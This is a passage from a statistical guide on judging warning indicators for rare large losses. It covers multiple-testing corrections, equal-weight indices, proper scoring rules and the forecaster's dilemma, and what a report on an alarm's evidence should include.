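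These results are evidence against indices that multiply the number of incidents by their average severity. That product is the total past loss, so doubling severity raises it as much as doubling frequency. The model with separate measures of frequency and severity fitted better than the one with the total, even after a penalty for its extra variable. One large loss can change the average severity a lot without helping much to predict losses in the next quarter. Severity from two and three years earlier predicted losses better than severity from the past year, which suggests averaging severity over several years.

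For system failures, higher past severity was associated with lower later losses. Curti and Migueis suggest this is because banks invest in more resilient systems after a large disruption. If so, a severity-weighted index would rise while the risk was falling.

The study is a limited guide to disasters because its main results concern the logarithm of losses, which gives the largest ones little influence, and because a loss that occurs once in five years is far smaller than one that could destroy a bank. Realised severity also differs from the NRC's weights, which estimate how bad an event could have been. The bank results are therefore a reason to count incidents and keep severity separate, but they are not evidence against weighting near misses by their potential severity.

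### Testing several indicators

Most operators have more than one candidate indicator. If 20 independent indicators are all useless, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest way to correct for testing several indicators is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 indicators and a 5% level, a p-value has to be below 0.0025 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the indicators are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

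In the nuclear programme's 2024 report, Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for a trend and found one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, with a p-value of 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time if nothing had changed. That figure is approximate because the groups overlap, but the p-value is still well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0056. The fall in precursors from 2011 to 2020 has a p-value of 0.00001, well below the threshold.

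Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of serious incidents needed, which is a problem when there are few. If an alarm is on half the time, a single test can reach significance with six incidents, provided they all occur while the alarm is on or all while it is off. With 20 indicators, it takes ten. Detecting a doubled incident rate 80% of the time then takes about 131 serious incidents instead of 69.

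Two methods reduce this problem. The first takes advantage of the overlap that indicators often have. The analyst shuffles the monthly losses, keeps each month's indicator readings together, and records the largest test statistic among the 20 indicators. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest statistic would be by chance. If the indicators are nearly identical, the critical value stays close to that of a single test. Like any permutation test, this method assumes that the months are interchangeable.

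The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the selected indicators. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05·k/20, and selects the first k indicators. The method suits an operator who is choosing which indicators to keep watching and can tolerate a few useless ones, but it is a poor basis for announcing that a particular alarm works. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

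### Combining indicators into one index

When two alarms are on together, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the alarms are independent both in months with a serious incident and in months without one. If two such alarms each have a ratio of 6, the combined ratio is 36, which raises the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 42%. If the second alarm only repeats the first, the combined ratio is 6 and the chance is 11%.

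Regression can allow for such overlap by fitting a weight to each indicator, but it needs a lot of data. With ten useless indicators and 20 interchangeable months, least squares will on average explain 10/19, or 53%, of the squared variation in losses, however heavy the tail. In the 20-month example, the $400 million month accounts for almost all of the squared variation, so the fitted weights would mostly reflect which indicators happened to be high the month before.

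When data are scarce, equal weights are usually safer. The analyst decides in advance which direction of each indicator means danger, measures each reading in standard deviations from that indicator's average, and takes the mean across indicators. This produces one index and requires one test, so no correction for multiple tests is needed. These weights apply to indicators, whereas some robust estimators weight individual months.

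Equal weights do lose information if some indicators are much better than others. Suppose that k independent indicators predict an outcome whose errors have a finite variance σ², such as the logarithm of losses. If β is the effect of one standard deviation of an indicator and β̄ is the average effect, fitted weights forecast better only when the number of months exceeds roughly

(k − 1)·σ² / Σ(β − β̄)²

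With ten indicators whose effects typically differ from the average by 0.1σ, that is 90 months. An index with five versions of the same near-miss count and one measure of security alerts is mostly a near-miss count, so the analyst should average near-duplicates into one indicator before building the index.

Abraham and colleagues combined incident counts with data on exposure, reporting delays and media attention, but judged this and similar methods inadequate for determining risk on their own. They recommend that a panel of experts use the results alongside its own knowledge. A panel can account for a new software release or a change in reporting rules that the index misses. But it can also explain away any result it dislikes, so its members should write down probabilities before they know the outcomes, and someone should score those probabilities against what happens.

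### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Judging forecasts this way rewards whoever raises the most alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes how a skilled forecaster can look worse than one who always predicts extremes when people judge forecasts only on extreme outcomes.

Three forecasters can illustrate this over 1,000 months with 20 serious incidents. The first always gives a 90% chance of a serious incident, and the second always gives 2%. The third uses the alarm with a likelihood ratio of 6 and gives 10.9% when it is on and 0.9% when it is off. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a serious incident and 0 otherwise. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for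 both scores.

| Forecast | Brier score, 20 serious months only | Brier score, all months | Log score, all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.010 | 0.794 | 2.26 |
| Always 2% | 0.960 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Based on the alarm | 0.869 | 0.0186 | 0.084 |

The alarmist seems almost perfect on the serious months alone, but over all months the alarmist is by far the worst and the forecaster who uses the alarm is the best.

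Both scores are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. The scores lose this property when an evaluator scores only the months that ended badly. A forecaster who expects this does best by always predicting disaster.

Analysts can still emphasise large losses, provided that they fix the emphasis in advance and score every month. For forecasts of the whole loss distribution, they can use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

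∫ w(z)·[F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast chance that the loss is at most z, y is the actual loss, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the actual loss was at most z and 0 otherwise. If w is 0 below $100 million and 1 above it, the score depends only on the chances a forecast gives to losses above $100 million. Months without such losses still count against a forecaster who gave them too high a chance.

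A proper score can show which forecast gave better probabilities for events that happen often enough to count, but even this requires a long record. Under the usual normal approximation, a Diebold–Mariano test of the last two log scores in the table would need about 1,500 months of data, or more than 120 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the alarm's advantage.

Scores can provide very little evidence about losses larger than any on record. Adding the one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss from the Bahadur–Savage example would raise a forecast's mean by $10 million a month but hardly change its score on any realistic record. A forecaster can also change the tail index α beyond the largest recorded loss with almost no effect on the score. A good score at $100 million is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is accurate at $10 billion.

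### What to report

A report on a warning signal should state the target quantity, the evidence about the tail, the results of several tests side by side, the results without the largest event, and the smallest effect detectable from the record. The 20-month example illustrates this.

The target might be the chance that losses exceed $5 million in a month, with mean losses as a second target. The analyst should report when they chose the target and threshold, how many indicators, thresholds and lags they tried, and whether staff acted on the alarm.

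The report should give the Hill estimate for the tail with and without the largest loss (here 0.68 and 1.96 above $5 million), plus the interval and the number of losses used for each. Readers can then see how much the evidence for infinite variance depends on one month.

The tests should appear together, each with the question it answers:

| Test | Question | p, all months | p without the $400 million month |
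|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Do mean losses differ? | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| Permutation of the difference in means | Are losses associated with the alarm at all? | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| Ranks | Is a month after an alarm usually worse? | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fisher's exact test | Are losses above $5 million more common? | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Pareto likelihood ratio, from $1 million | Does the tail index differ? | 0.04 | 0.17 |

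An analyst could use this table to support almost any conclusion by reporting a single row. The t-test is significant only when the disaster is excluded, and the tail model only when it is included. The permutation test is significant either way, but if the company had tried one other alarm, the Bonferroni correction would double that test's p-value to 0.052. Together, the tests give some evidence that losses are associated with the alarm but no reliable evidence that it predicts disasters.

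The right-hand column shows how much the results depend on one month. It should never replace the full results, because the $400 million loss happened and is the kind of loss the alarm is meant to predict.

The report should also state the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Suppose 10% of months without an alarm have losses above $5 million. With ten months in each group, Fisher's exact test has 80% power only if about 78% of months after an alarm have losses that large. The p-value of 0.087 is therefore consistent with the risk being two or three times as high after an alarm, and also with it being no higher.
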